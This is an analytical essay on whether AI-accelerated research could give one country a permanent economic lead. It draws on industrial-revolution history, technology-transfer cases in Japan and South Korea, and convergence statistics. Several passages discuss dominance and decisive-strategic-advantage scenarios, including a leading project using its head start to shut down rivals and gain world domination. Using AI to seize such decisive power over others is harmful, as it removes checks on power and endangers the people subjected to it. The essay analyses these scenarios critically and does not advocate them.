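# Catch-up growth and AI research: could one country gain a permanent lead?

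## What catching up, diverging and irreversible mean

From about 1800, the countries that industrialised grew much faster than the rest of the world, and the income gap between the two groups widened for generations. Economic historians call this the Great Divergence. Other countries bought or copied the machines and methods behind it, hired people who understood them, or stole the plans, and some closed most of the gap. Catch-up growth is the growth a poorer country gets by adopting what others have already developed. It can be faster than growth in the richest countries because finding out what works is the hard part, and others have already done it.

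Technologies before AI raised output, but people still did the research that improved them. AI systems now do some research themselves, including research on AI. If better AI systems speed up AI research enough, the country with the best systems might improve them faster than other countries can copy them, and the gap might never close.

In January 2026, the US Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, published a paper on whether AI could widen the gaps between countries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether the world should expect a second Great Divergence if AI proves as transformative as the industrial revolution, but never answers yes or no. It describes the last 25 years as a period of convergence, because the richest nations grew more slowly than many developing ones. It then compares countries on AI investment, performance and adoption,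 and finds the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. The gaps in performance are small. The paper cites a Microsoft finding that only seven countries have a model among the world's top 200, and that the last of the seven, Israel, trails the United States by 11 months. The paper also argues for the administration's AI policy, which fills its closing pages.

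The paper's most consequential choice is to cover only "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do some human tasks but not all. It sets aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do every intellectual task a person can. The estimates it collects for narrow AI add between 1 and 45 per cent to the level of GDP, mostly over about ten years. One-off gains like these could open gaps between countries but would not keep widening them. The paper raises the prospect of a second divergence, but a lasting one is most plausible in an economy where machines could do everything. For that case, the Council only cites a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson of 45 per cent growth every year.

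### Using a technology and making the next one

A country may trail because it makes little use of existing technology, such as power stations, robots and modern business software. It may also trail because it lacks the laboratories, specialists or compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs) to develop new technology. People who argue about AI and national power often confuse these two gaps.

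Countries that are behind can copy existing technology. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that software and knowledge about algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Copying still takes time and effort. It also requires absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use what others have developed, and Bostrom observes that firms do original research partly to build this capacity. A country without engineers or reliable electricity can have a technology's designs and get nothing from them. But these obstacles are mostly within the follower country, which can work on them.

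A lead in research capability is harder to copy because it is a lead in the rate of discovery. A follower that copies last year's result gains only that result. To hold its position, it must keep copying as fast as the leader discovers, and to get ahead it must make its own discoveries.

AI blurs this line because a model that can do AI research is both a research workforce and a finished product, a file of trained parameters that a thief could carry across a border. A follower that obtains the file gets the workforce as it was on that date. It still needs compute to run the model, and a chip, unlike an algorithm, cannot be used in two places at once. Bostrom similarly argues that if every developer had the same algorithms and source code, the remaining differences would come mainly from unequal computation and data. Copying could therefore close part of a research lead, but not the part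 that consists of hardware.

The two gaps can also move separately. A post on the growth-economics blog ChatGDP mentions a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time, partly for advice on crypto trading. The friend has access to a leading product, but Benin has no share in making it, and using it has little effect on the country's output. A country can also catch up in making models without catching up in income. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match the best American models despite US restrictions on chip exports. A short companion essay to a RAND study, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cautions that such a release may close a gap in capability but leave gaps in deployment and infrastructure, and that incomes depend on those.

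### The same lag, a different ratio

Two common measures describe how far a follower is behind a leader. The level gap is the ratio between them at one date. By ChatGDP's figures, income per person in Britain was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The time lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Microsoft's figure of 11 months is a time lag.

The two can behave differently. Suppose the follower follows the leader's path exactly, *D* years later, and the leader grows at a steady rate *g*. The level gap is then (1 + *g*) raised to the power *D*.

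| Time lag | Leader grows 2% a year | Leader grows 18% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| 5 years | 1.10 | 2.29 |
| 10 years | 1.22 | 5.23 |

A growth rate of about 2 per cent is typical of rich countries. ChatGDP takes the 18 per cent from a 2024 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, as the pace of a fully automated economy. Ten years is the blog's central guess for how long poor countries will trail in putting AI to productive use. Most economists would not accept either the 18 per cent or the ten years as a forecast, and the blog concedes that mainstream estimates put AI's effect on growth at tenths of a percentage point. The mechanism does not depend on the exact figures, though. ChatGDP compares it to cyclists in the Tour de France reaching a descent. The distance between them grows even if they all pedal equally hard, because the same gap in seconds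 now covers more road.

A follower can even catch up in years while falling behind in income, and both descriptions are correct. If it halves its lag from ten years to five while the leader's growth rises from 2 to 18 per cent, the ratio of the leader's income to its own rises from 1.22 to 2.29 once both are growing at the new rate. To keep the ratio at 1.22, the follower would have to cut its lag to about 14 months.

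The widening can also stop. If growth jumps to 18 per cent in the leading country and makes the same jump in the follower ten years later, the ratio climbs from 1.2 to 5.2 during those ten years and then stays there. With a fixed lag, the ratio keeps climbing only if growth keeps speeding up. The research organisation Forethought bases its argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) on this distinction: countries that share one exponential growth rate keep their relative sizes, while growth that accelerates as an economy gets larger turns a small initial lead into a large one.

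Measures of AI capability work the same way. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the length of task AI systems can complete had doubled every seven months for six years. At that pace, an 11-month lag is a threefold difference in task length. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, the same lag would be an almost ninefold difference.

Kokotajlo (2019), *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, applies the idea to military power. He suggests, though he says he is no historian, that several times in the last 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. A three-year lead would be equivalent if progress ran 10 times faster than in the industrial revolution, and a lead of about four months if it ran 100 times faster. His conclusion also depends on leaks and spying not speeding up in proportion, an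 assumption he states but is not very confident in. If they did, the time lag would shrink about as fast as growth rose, and the leader would be no further ahead than before.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Sometimes the word means that the ratio keeps growing. The leader grows faster than the follower year after year, though the follower may also be getting richer. Data on national incomes and models of economic growth are most directly relevant to this claim.

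Diverging can also mean that the follower reaches each milestone after a longer delay than the last. If the leader grows at 2 per cent a year and the follower at 1 per cent, this lag grows by roughly half a year every year. Dated comparisons between AI developers are the natural evidence for a growing lag. This condition is harder to meet when progress feeds on itself. If two countries obey the same law of growth, and each improves at a pace set only by the level it has already reached, the one behind retraces the leader's path after a fixed delay. The ratio between them may become enormous while the lag stays at, say, eight months. For the lag to grow, something has to hold the follower back, such as a shortage of chips or a blockade.

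Whether a lead is irreversible depends on what the follower can do about it. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), uses its title term for a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower's feasible policies can no longer restore the balance "on relevant strategic timescales". A sensible threshold is that the follower's own feasible efforts would not close the gap within decades, since a gap that lasts sixty years is in effect permanent for the governments that have to live with it. By that standard, a gap could grow for ten years and still be reversible because a change of policy would work, while a steady gap could be irreversible. Evidence on irreversibility includes past attempts to block the spread of technology and simulations in which the follower reacts.

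Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a claim about power, while Sytsma's is about economic balance. In Katja Grace's summary (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), an actor has such an advantage when its technology and other assets would be enough for "complete world domination", whether or not it chooses to use them. The idea explains why a constant lag might not be reassuring. If progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. The second project would get there some months later if left alone, but if the leader used those months to shut it down, the lead would become permanent.

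### Diffusion or dominance

Some people expect AI to spread as other technologies have. Sytsma describes them as seeing AI as transformative but diffusive, meaning that rivals invest, imitate and shift resources, early advantages erode, and the main uncertainty is how long that takes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives the reasoning in a guest passage in Grace's post. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. It will usually sell or lease its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano thinks a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Anyone who predicts a lasting lead therefore has to explain why AI would differ from other technologies.

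That is a fair demand, but the number fits a company rather than a country. Forethought puts the United States at about a quarter of world output. By the same rough arithmetic, a country of that size would match all the others combined if it were three times as productive. For countries, then, the case for diffusion has to rest much more on others copying the leader than on their combined size.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the opposing view the dominance doctrine. It reports this view without endorsing it, alongside an "extinction" doctrine, whose adherents expect people to lose control of superintelligent AI, and a "replacement" doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order. The dominance argument is roughly that at some point AI systems do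 most or all of the work of improving AI, and the supply of human experts stops limiting progress. Shortages of compute or energy may still slow progress for a while, but AI can help there too, for instance by designing better chips. From then on, the pace depends only on how good the best AI systems are at AI research. The leader has the best systems, so it improves fastest, and even a small initial lead becomes insurmountable.

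People close to the industry have made this claim seriously. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch deck, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its holder a decisive military advantage and thought a lead of only months might be enough.

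Two developers compounding at the same exponential rate keep the same ratio and the same lag, however fast the rate. Amadori and colleagues therefore argue too quickly when they describe progress under automated research as "exponentially compounding" and infer that any gap could only grow. The doctrine needs the stronger assumption that better AI raises the *rate* of improvement and keeps raising it.

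The argument for a permanent lead also assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader. That is hard to defend if, as the argument supposes, the pace of progress depends only on the quality of the best AI system, because a single successful theft of that system would put the follower level. If the pace also depends on compute, theft is not enough to catch up, but a small software lead does not decide who stays ahead either, and the outcome depends heavily on who has the chips.

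## The industrial revolution and the countries that caught up

The gap between Britain and the rest of the world opened slowly. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769 and Richard Arkwright's first spinning factory began operating in 1771, but steam added little to British productivity until after 1830. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) gives the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's explanation that the industries using steam early on were a small part of the economy. British growth was unusual more for its persistence than for its speed. If two countries start level and one grows at 1 per cent a year while the other does not grow, the first is twice as rich after seventy years.

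Historians disagree about why the industrial revolution began in Britain. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), argued that living standards in the richest part of China were about as high as England's until well into the eighteenth century. He argued that Britain then pulled ahead because it had coal close at hand and American colonies to supply the cotton, sugar and timber that its own land could not. Robert Allen emphasizes prices. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour paid for itself in Lancashire but would have lost money in France or India. Joel Mokyr attributes the industrial revolution to "useful knowledge". People in Enlightenment Europe published descriptions of how things worked, and craftsmen and scientists could build on each other's results.

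These explanations address why Britain industrialized first, but they give much less reason why other countries would stay behind. Ships can carry coal and cotton, people can translate books, and engineers kept improving the machines until they were profitable at lower wages too. If a follower only had to adopt existing machines, the first divergence was a gap in the use of technology rather than in research.

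Cotton spinning was the first industry to move into factories. Many countries had the technology within a generation, but Britain kept most of the trade for 140 years. *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark, 1987) lists when each country got its first modern spinning mill. France had one by 1778, the Ruhr by 1784, the United States by 1791 and Russia by 1793. In 1817 a British trading firm shipped a steam-powered mill to Calcutta. When a group of Alsatian manufacturers toured English factories in 1833, they "saw nothing particularly interesting". Yet in 1911 Britain still had 40 per cent of the world's factory spindles and 81 per cent of net exports of cotton yarn and cloth.

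### Bans that leaked

Britain used the law to try to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws against the emigration of artisans and the export of machinery, passed between 1695 and 1799. An act of 1749 made it a crime to entice workers in any British or Irish manufacturing industry to go abroad. An Irish act of 1785 set the penalty for recruiting textile workers at £500 and a year in prison.

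Foreign governments and employers recruited British artisans anyway. *On Early Technology Transfer*, by the industrial-heritage network ERIH, describes how John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester, spent decades working for the French government, collecting tools and samples and luring skilled Englishmen to France. In 1824 witnesses told a parliamentary committee that French agents were still visiting English workshops, probably at mealtimes, and offering high wages. By Clark's figures, about two thousand British artisans had moved to the Continent by 1825. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's later research, smugglers also loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance for it.

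Many British industrialists also disliked the policy because it cost them customers and gave other countries a reason to build their own machines, as Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* explains. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found from the Board of Trade's records that the bans became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce. Parliament repealed many of them in 1824 and 1825 but kept some control over machinery exports until 1843.

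A machine was often useless without someone who understood it. In 1783 a spinning mule, then the most advanced machine for fine yarn, reached Philadelphia from England, and nobody there could assemble it. In the 1820s British engineers argued before Parliament about how much a foreigner needed to copy a machine. Henry Maudslay, a London toolmaker, thought the French could work from drawings in an encyclopaedia. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow replied that even a model was not enough and that a copyist needed a full-sized machine to take apart. Jeremy suspects that both sides were generalising from their own trades. He adds that a country's first machines had to come with an informed mechanic, but once local people had mastered the system, later improvements could arrive on paper.

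The United States went through both stages. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a builder of textile machinery and decided to emigrate. He built spinning frames in Rhode Island from memory. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, obtained the design of the power loom during a visit to Britain in 1810 and 1811 and had it working in Massachusetts within a few years. A century later, the United States was ahead. Clark estimates that one New England cotton worker did as much work in 1910 as one and a half British workers. Only North America had widely adopted the automatic loom by then.

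Nobody knows how fast the machines would have spread without the bans, but the bans cannot have held back countries with good mechanics for very long. France had its first mill seven years after England, and the United States had its first twenty years after England. After 1843 Britain sold its machinery legally to almost anyone, and it still had four-fifths of the export trade nearly seventy years later, so something other than secrecy was protecting its position.

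### Japan's dictionaries

Japan began much further behind. For much of the previous two centuries, it had kept out most foreign books on pain of death. American warships forced it open in 1854, and in 1868 a new government, acting in the name of the Meiji emperor, made learning from the West official policy. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, argue that the hard part of learning from the West was reading its technical books. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that in 1870, 84 per cent of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

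The Japanese language did not have words for the railway or the telegraph. Ishikawa Masatatsu, who founded Japan's first cotton mill, learned about machine spinning from an English book. He could read Dutch but not English, and it took a year to have the book translated. His mill opened in 1867, eleven years after his lord had hired him as an adviser.

The Japanese government first paid scholars to compile English–Japanese dictionaries, which appeared in 1862 and, in a much larger version, in 1871. The scholars built new terms from Chinese characters that every literate Japanese person already knew, so "telegraph" became *denshin*, or "electric message". Translations of Western technical books followed, rising from a total of 8 between 1500 and 1860 to 608 by 1900. Three-quarters of the translators whom Juhász and colleagues could trace worked for the state. This makes sense because a private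 publisher could not stop rivals from paraphrasing a translation.

The government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers to teach skills that could not be learned from a manual. An official buying equipment abroad had already said that Japan needed "a live machine" as well as a dead one. By 1890 nine in ten boys and seven in ten girls were in elementary school. A new land tax paid for much of this, and by 1884 Japan was raising eight times as much tax per person as China.

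For fifteen years after 1868, manufactures made up no more than about a quarter of Japan's exports. Their share rose to around 60 per cent between 1883 and 1896, just after the technical literature available in Japanese had grown to match that of the larger European languages.

To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely the vocabulary of each industry's manuals matched that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. A closer match meant that the industry had more to learn from Britain. In Japan, exports from an industry one standard deviation higher on this measure grew 12 percentage points a year faster between 1880 and 1910. Other poor countries show no such pattern, and Japan did not until the 1890s. That timing makes the result much more convincing than a simple correlation. But schools and foreign teachers arrived in the same decades and must also explain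 some of the growth. Juhász and colleagues call access to technical knowledge necessary but not sufficient.

The finding also complicates the idea that the first divergence was about using known technology, because in practice most of the world's entrepreneurs, unlike those in Manchester and Mulhouse, did not yet know the technology.

Even Japan took a long time to catch up. The patents in the study were at least thirty years old when Japanese manufactured exports took off, and income per person did not reach western European levels until about the early 1970s, a century after the Meiji government took power.

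### South Korea's contracts

South Korea bought much of its technology openly, and firms had to file the contracts with the government. Choi and Shim (2026), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, digitised all 1,634 contracts signed from 1970 to 1982. More than half were with Japanese companies. Nearly all the contracts covered blueprints or training, not just permission to use a patent, and the seller had to ensure that the Korean firm could make a specified product to an agreed quality by a set date.

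Between 1973 and 1979, the government subsidised deals to buy foreign technology in heavy industry, mainly with cheap credit, and heavy manufacturing grew from 6 to 13 per cent of GDP. To separate the effect of the technology from the quality of the firms that bought it, Choi and Shim compared firms that completed a deal with similar firms whose foreign partner had cancelled for reasons outside the buyer's control. Completing the deal raised sales by 61 per cent. Nearby firms also gained and became more likely to buy foreign technology themselves.

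That last effect could trap a country, because if adopting a technology is most profitable when neighbouring firms have already done so, every firm may wait for the others. In Choi and Shim's model, the temporary subsidies moved South Korea out of this trap permanently, and without them heavy manufacturing's share of GDP would have settled 27 per cent lower. The estimate depends on the model, but such a trap could explain why a poor country might stay behind for decades and then catch up quickly after a change of policy.

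The South Korean steelmaker POSCO is an example of catch-up within one company. In a 1968 report, the World Bank called South Korea's plan for a large steel mill premature. The government went ahead anyway, using about $100 million of Japanese compensation for colonial rule. Lee and Lee (2009), in *Case Study of POSCO*, describe how Japanese firms designed the plant and an Australian steelmaker checked the designs, because POSCO did not know enough to judge them. The company sent about 1,500 employees abroad for training before 1980. Production began in 1973. In 1975 POSCO needed three times as many hours of work as the Japanese industry to ship a ton of steel. By 1984 it needed only about one and a half times as many. In 1986 it was teaching managers and workers at a renovated American mill.

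Copying foreign technology helps a country less as it catches up. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that the further behind a country is, the more it can borrow and the faster it can grow once growth begins. In *From Adoption to Innovation*, Choi and Shim (2024) found the same pattern among firms in 8,346 Korean technology contracts up to 1993. Firms far behind their foreign supplier gained the most productivity and paid the lowest fees. As the gap narrowed, the gains shrank, and suppliers charged more because they were now training a competitor. In their model, a firm that only buys technology cannot overtake the firm that sells it.

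South Korea therefore had to start inventing. Choi and Shim's revised *From Adoption to Innovation* (2026) estimates that the contribution of purchased technology to productivity growth fell from 31 to 5 per cent between 1973 and 2023, while the contribution of the country's own innovation rose from 2 to 24 per cent. Korean firms held less than 0.01 per cent of US patents in the 1970s and 7 per cent in the 2010s, the third-largest share.

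The 2024 version of the model also gives a reason for bans like Britain's. When Choi and Shim simulated a ban on all technology sales to South Korea, Korean welfare fell by 6.7 per cent and welfare in the supplying country rose by 4.6 per cent. Each firm that sells its technology collects the fee but ignores the competition it creates for other firms at home, so a government may want to stop sales that its own companies want to make. The gain was largest early on. In the long run the supplying country lost export sales because South Korea was poorer, and it had less to learn from Korean firms.

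### Why buying the machines was not enough

Few countries caught up. Juhász and colleagues define a high-income country as one with at least half of US income per person. By their count, all such countries today are English-speaking, close to England, or rich in natural resources, except for Japan and its former colonies. Any explanation has to account for the many countries that could buy the same machines but did not get rich.

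Low wages should have made catching up easy. In 1910 a Chinese mill worker earned about a tenth of the British wage, and a mill cost only 28 per cent more to build in China. Clark calculated that if Chinese mills had used labour as the British did, a million dollars invested in Shanghai would have become at least $54 million in twenty years, against less than $5 million in Lancashire. Nothing like that happened, and Clark then counted the machines that each worker actually tended.

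| Region, about 1910 | Weekly wage | Machinery per worker (in looms) | Cost judged by wages (England = 1) | Cost at actual staffing (England = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Germany | $3.80 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

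Chinese mills used about four times as many workers per machine as English ones, which offset much of the saving from lower wages. After adjusting for this and for mills that ran longer hours, Clark found that only Japan, India and China could undercut Britain, and these were the countries that competed with it abroad.

Clark found that cheap labour explained little of the extra staffing in low-wage countries' mills. Extra workers make sense only if they save something else, and the machines in these countries ran no faster and used no less material. Even on a generous assumption about output, using more labour to save on machines and material could explain only about a seventh of the extra workers in China. Clark also ruled out training and management as explanations, and concluded that local culture determined how hard or how well people worked.

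Clark's conclusion about culture is less certain than the counts behind it, because "culture" was his name for whatever remained after he had ruled out the causes he could measure. Wilkins (1987) soon discussed the role of management in a published comment, *Efficiency and Management*. Juhász and colleagues cite research on Japanese mills in the 1890s which found that mills with a college-educated engineer mixed their cotton differently and were more productive. Successful mills may have been better able to hire engineers, but the pattern fits poorly with a fixed national habit of work. Japan's handicap also didn't last, and by the mid-1930s the country was exporting more cotton cloth than Britain.

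The economist Moses Abramovitz argued in a 1986 article, "Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind", that a country grows fastest when its technology is backward but its "social capability" is not. By this he meant education and the institutions that let people organise large firms, raise money and move into new kinds of work. The term includes the absorptive capacity of engineers and firms, but is broader. Nakano (2016), who interviewed Japanese engineers about the building of POSCO's steelworks, similarly credits South Korea's university-trained engineers as part of the country's "social capacity".

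Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew quite how to measure social capability, so there is a danger of inferring it from whether a country grew. China is a more useful test because one part of social capability, the supply of technical books in Chinese, can be counted. The number of these books rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s under premier Zhou Enlai, who had studied in Japan. But income in 1961 was barely higher than in 1950, and growth did not pick up until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution. China had the books, but growth came only after the government changed the policies that had kept people from using them.

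### Spreading a technology through an economy

Rich countries also differ in how well they use technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this difference decides which of them becomes the most powerful. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which have uses throughout an economy. In his account, the winner is the country that spreads such a technology through the most industries at home, wherever it was invented. The usual explanation is that a country invents something important, dominates the new industry and grows powerful on the profits. Ding argues that spreading a technology depends more on a large supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant ones.

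Ding's strongest example is from the late nineteenth century. Germany led the world in chemistry and the chemical industry, but the United States became the stronger economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and standardised parts across American industries, helped by schools that trained many mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip, but American businesses used computers more widely.

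Crafts's finding about steam fits this view, since a technology confined to a few industries cannot do much for a whole economy. But Ding studies only three industrial revolutions, and the United States also had a huge domestic market and plenty of land, coal and immigrants. The cases show fairly well that inventing first is not enough when rivals can get the technology, as they could in all three. They cannot show whether it would be enough if the inventor could keep the technology from rivals entirely.

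### When research became organised

The inventors of the early textile machines were mostly craftsmen and entrepreneurs working for themselves. Lacking research laboratories put a country at little disadvantage, because hardly any existed. That changed in the later nineteenth century, and the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead later called the century's greatest invention "the invention of the method of invention". In 1856 an English student, William Perkin, accidentally made the first commercially successful synthetic dye while trying to make quinine. German companies then hired university chemists to look for more dyes full-time in permanent laboratories, and by 1914 the companies were making most of the world's supply. In the United States, Thomas Edison opened his laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, in 1876.

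The claim that the first divergence was about using known technology fits Britain's early lead well, although much of the world could not read about that technology. It fits less well after about 1870, because a leading country then had laboratories as well as factories. A country that copied a German dye still lacked the chemists who were working on the next one.

South Korea's rise in the patent tables shows that a follower could also close a gap in research in about forty years. South Korea did this largely by training people. Between 1965 and 1970, the number of researchers in its government institutes rose from 2,135 to 5,628. Kishtainy thinks AI is probably another new method of invention. If so, training people may no longer be enough to catch up, a problem that none of the countries that caught up in the past faced.

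## What cross-country data show about convergence

Japan and South Korea are famous because they caught up. A study of countries that are rich today will find that those that started poorer gained on those that started richer, because it leaves out the countries that stayed poor. To learn how common catching up is, economists have to compare as many countries as they can, including those that kept no records.

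### The widening since 1870

In *Divergence, Big Time*, Pritchett (1997) worked around the missing records by estimating the lowest income a country could have had. He argued that no country in 1870 could have had an income per person below $250 a year, in 1985 dollars adjusted for local prices. Nobody has observed consistently lower incomes anywhere, and on less than that people would have eaten too little, and lost too many children, for populations to grow as they did. American income in 1870 was $2,063, so the United States was at most about nine times as rich as the poorest country. That ratio rose to 38 by 1960 and 45 by 1990. If the poorest country's income in 1870 was above $250, the gap was smaller then and has widened even more since.

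Average incomes also diverged, which matters because a ratio between two extremes can mislead. Pritchett estimates that seventeen advanced economies had about 2.4 times the average income of other countries in 1870 and 4.5 times in 1990. Incomes within the group of seventeen converged strongly.

Rapid catch-up was rare between 1960 and 1990. Only 11 of 108 developing countries, including South Korea, grew by more than 4.2 per cent a year, and 16 became poorer.

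### Converging on what?

Economists use "convergence" in two senses. Unconditional convergence means that poor countries grow faster than rich ones on average, whatever else differs between them. Pritchett's figures rule this out for 1870 to 1990. Conditional convergence means that a poor country grows faster than a rich one if the two have similar schooling, policies and other features that affect growth. Under conditional convergence, each country moves toward its own long-run income level, and it grows faster the further below that level it is.

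The best-known estimate of the speed of convergence comes from a 1992 paper by Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin. They found that poorer American states closed about 2 per cent of their gap with richer states each year. Among countries, they found convergence only after allowing for differences in school enrolment and government consumption, and the rate was again about 2 per cent (summarised in Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, 2021). At that pace, half of a gap closes in 35 years.

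Conditional convergence is compatible with a permanent income gap. Suppose a country has a tenth of American income, and its schools and institutions could support a fifth. If it converges towards that level at 2 per cent a year, it will have about 14 per cent of American income after 35 years, and it will never exceed 20 per cent.

### Poor countries start to gain

Patel and colleagues tested for unconditional convergence in 124 countries from 2000 to 2019. They left out oil exporters and very small countries, and gave every other country equal weight. This time the poorer countries did grow faster. They found no reliable convergence for any starting year before the mid-1990s, but found it for later starting years in all three standard income datasets. For example, American income per person was 17 times India's in 1950, nearly 30 times in 1990 and 9 times in 2017.

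The share of low-income countries that ended the decade poorer than they began it also fell, from 42 per cent in the 1980s to 16 per cent in the 2000s and the 2010s.

The catch-up was very slow, though. Patel and colleagues estimate that closing half the gap would take about 170 years. They measure gaps as proportions, so a country with a tenth of rich countries' income today would still have less than a third after 170 years.

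*Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) reached a similar result by measuring growth over successive ten-year periods. Rich countries pulled away between 1985 and 1995, and poor countries gained on them between 2005 and 2015.

| Study | Type of convergence | Period | Share of gap closed each year | Years to close half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barro and Sala-i-Martin | Conditional | 1960–85 | 2% | 35 |
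| Kremer and colleagues | Unconditional | 1985–95 | −0.5% | Gap widened |
| Kremer and colleagues | Unconditional | 2005–15 | 0.7% | About 100 |
| Patel and colleagues | Unconditional | 2000–19 | 0.4% | About 170 |

Kremer and colleagues also looked for a reason. Of the 20 national characteristics they could follow over time, including investment, schooling and political institutions, 17 had become more alike across countries. Many had also stopped predicting growth. In 1985, a country that scored one standard deviation higher on political rights was predicted to grow 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the next decade. By 2005 that advantage had almost vanished. Kremer and colleagues take two explanations seriously. Perhaps only disastrous institutions slow a country's growth, and fewer countries now have them. Or the growth studies of the 1990s, which tested many variables on few countries,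 may have been partly fitting noise. The second possibility is a good reason not to forecast from regressions like these.

### Did anything really change?

Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, argue that the turn to convergence is a statistical artefact. The usual test treats all countries as heading for the same income. They instead gave each country its own permanent advantage or handicap (a country fixed effect) and estimated a separate speed of convergence for each. In the full sample, 88 per cent of countries were converging on their own long-run levels, while the usual test found no convergence. The average of these separate speeds barely changed from decade to decade, and they concluded that the size of the error in the usual test had changed instead. They also found that democracy was as good for growth as before.

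Kremer and colleagues reply that fixed effects remove what they want to study. Fixed effects treat a poor country's handicap as permanent, so a test that uses them can't detect the handicap shrinking. When Kremer and colleagues let the handicaps vary by decade, the handicaps converged too.

Kremer and colleagues have the better argument about gaps between countries. Poor countries grew faster than rich ones after 2000, and the choice of regression does not change that. A country that is converging on its own low long-run level is not catching up with other countries. The criticism weakens their explanation more, because nobody has shown that the process of growth changed around 1990. If it did not, the gains may not last.

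Convergence was already showing some signs of fading. According to Patel and colleagues, low-income countries outgrew high-income ones by 1.5 percentage points a year in the 2000s but by only 0.65 points in the 2010s. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that convergence could be temporary, caused for instance by high commodity prices, although it still appears when they exclude resource-rich countries. Both datasets end before the pandemic. The Council of Economic Advisers was right to describe most of the last 25 years as a period of convergence, but that is a short time compared with the centuries of divergence before it.

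Gains for poor countries also don't necessarily reach poor people. *Growing Pains?*, a published comment on Kremer and colleagues' paper, points out that inequality within countries rose over the same period.

### Getting the machines and getting the output

Income can rise because a country has more machines and schooling, or because it produces more with what it has. Economists call the second source of growth total factor productivity, or TFP. They measure it as the output that capital and labour don't explain, so it includes technology but also management, institutions and measurement error.

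*Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an IMF working paper by Imam and Temple (2026), measures how often countries move up in TFP relative to the United States. It sorts countries into four groups, the lowest with less than 65 per cent of the American level, and follows them in five-year steps from 1960 to 2015, for a total of 1,097 observations. A country in the lowest group had an 88.6 per cent chance of still being there five years later. Dividing five years by the 11.4 per cent chance of leaving gives a mean exit time of 44 years. When the same observations were sorted by capital, the mean exit time from the lowest group was 16 years, and for human capital, measured mainly by schooling, it was 32. Countries caught up faster in equipment and education than in how productively they used them.

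In a 2018 paper, the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found a related pattern in individual technologies. They separated how long a technology takes to reach a country from how intensively the country then uses it. Over the past two centuries, the delay before new technologies reached poor countries fell closer to the delay for rich countries, but the gap in how intensively they used them widened. A country can therefore have up-to-date technologies and still be falling behind in output.

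Human capital seems to make a large difference to which countries escape low productivity. Imam and Temple split their observations each year at the median level of human capital. The mean exit time from the lowest productivity group was 79 years for observations below the median and 28 years for those above it. That corresponds to about a 6 per cent chance of leaving in any five-year period for the lower half and 18 per cent for the upper half.

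Part of this contrast arises because better-educated countries in the lowest group tended to start nearer its upper edge, so they had less far to go. Once Imam and Temple allowed for each country's exact starting productivity and income, human capital no longer predicted which countries would leave the group, but it still predicted how much a country's productivity would grow relative to the American level. They treat schooling as a marker for a wider set of abilities, such as good management and a capable state, and do not claim that more schooling alone would cut the wait from 79 years to 28.

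The waiting times also depend on how the groups are defined. If the boundaries move with the world distribution, the overall mean exit time falls from 44 years to 29. These are averages based on past odds, not forecasts for any particular country.

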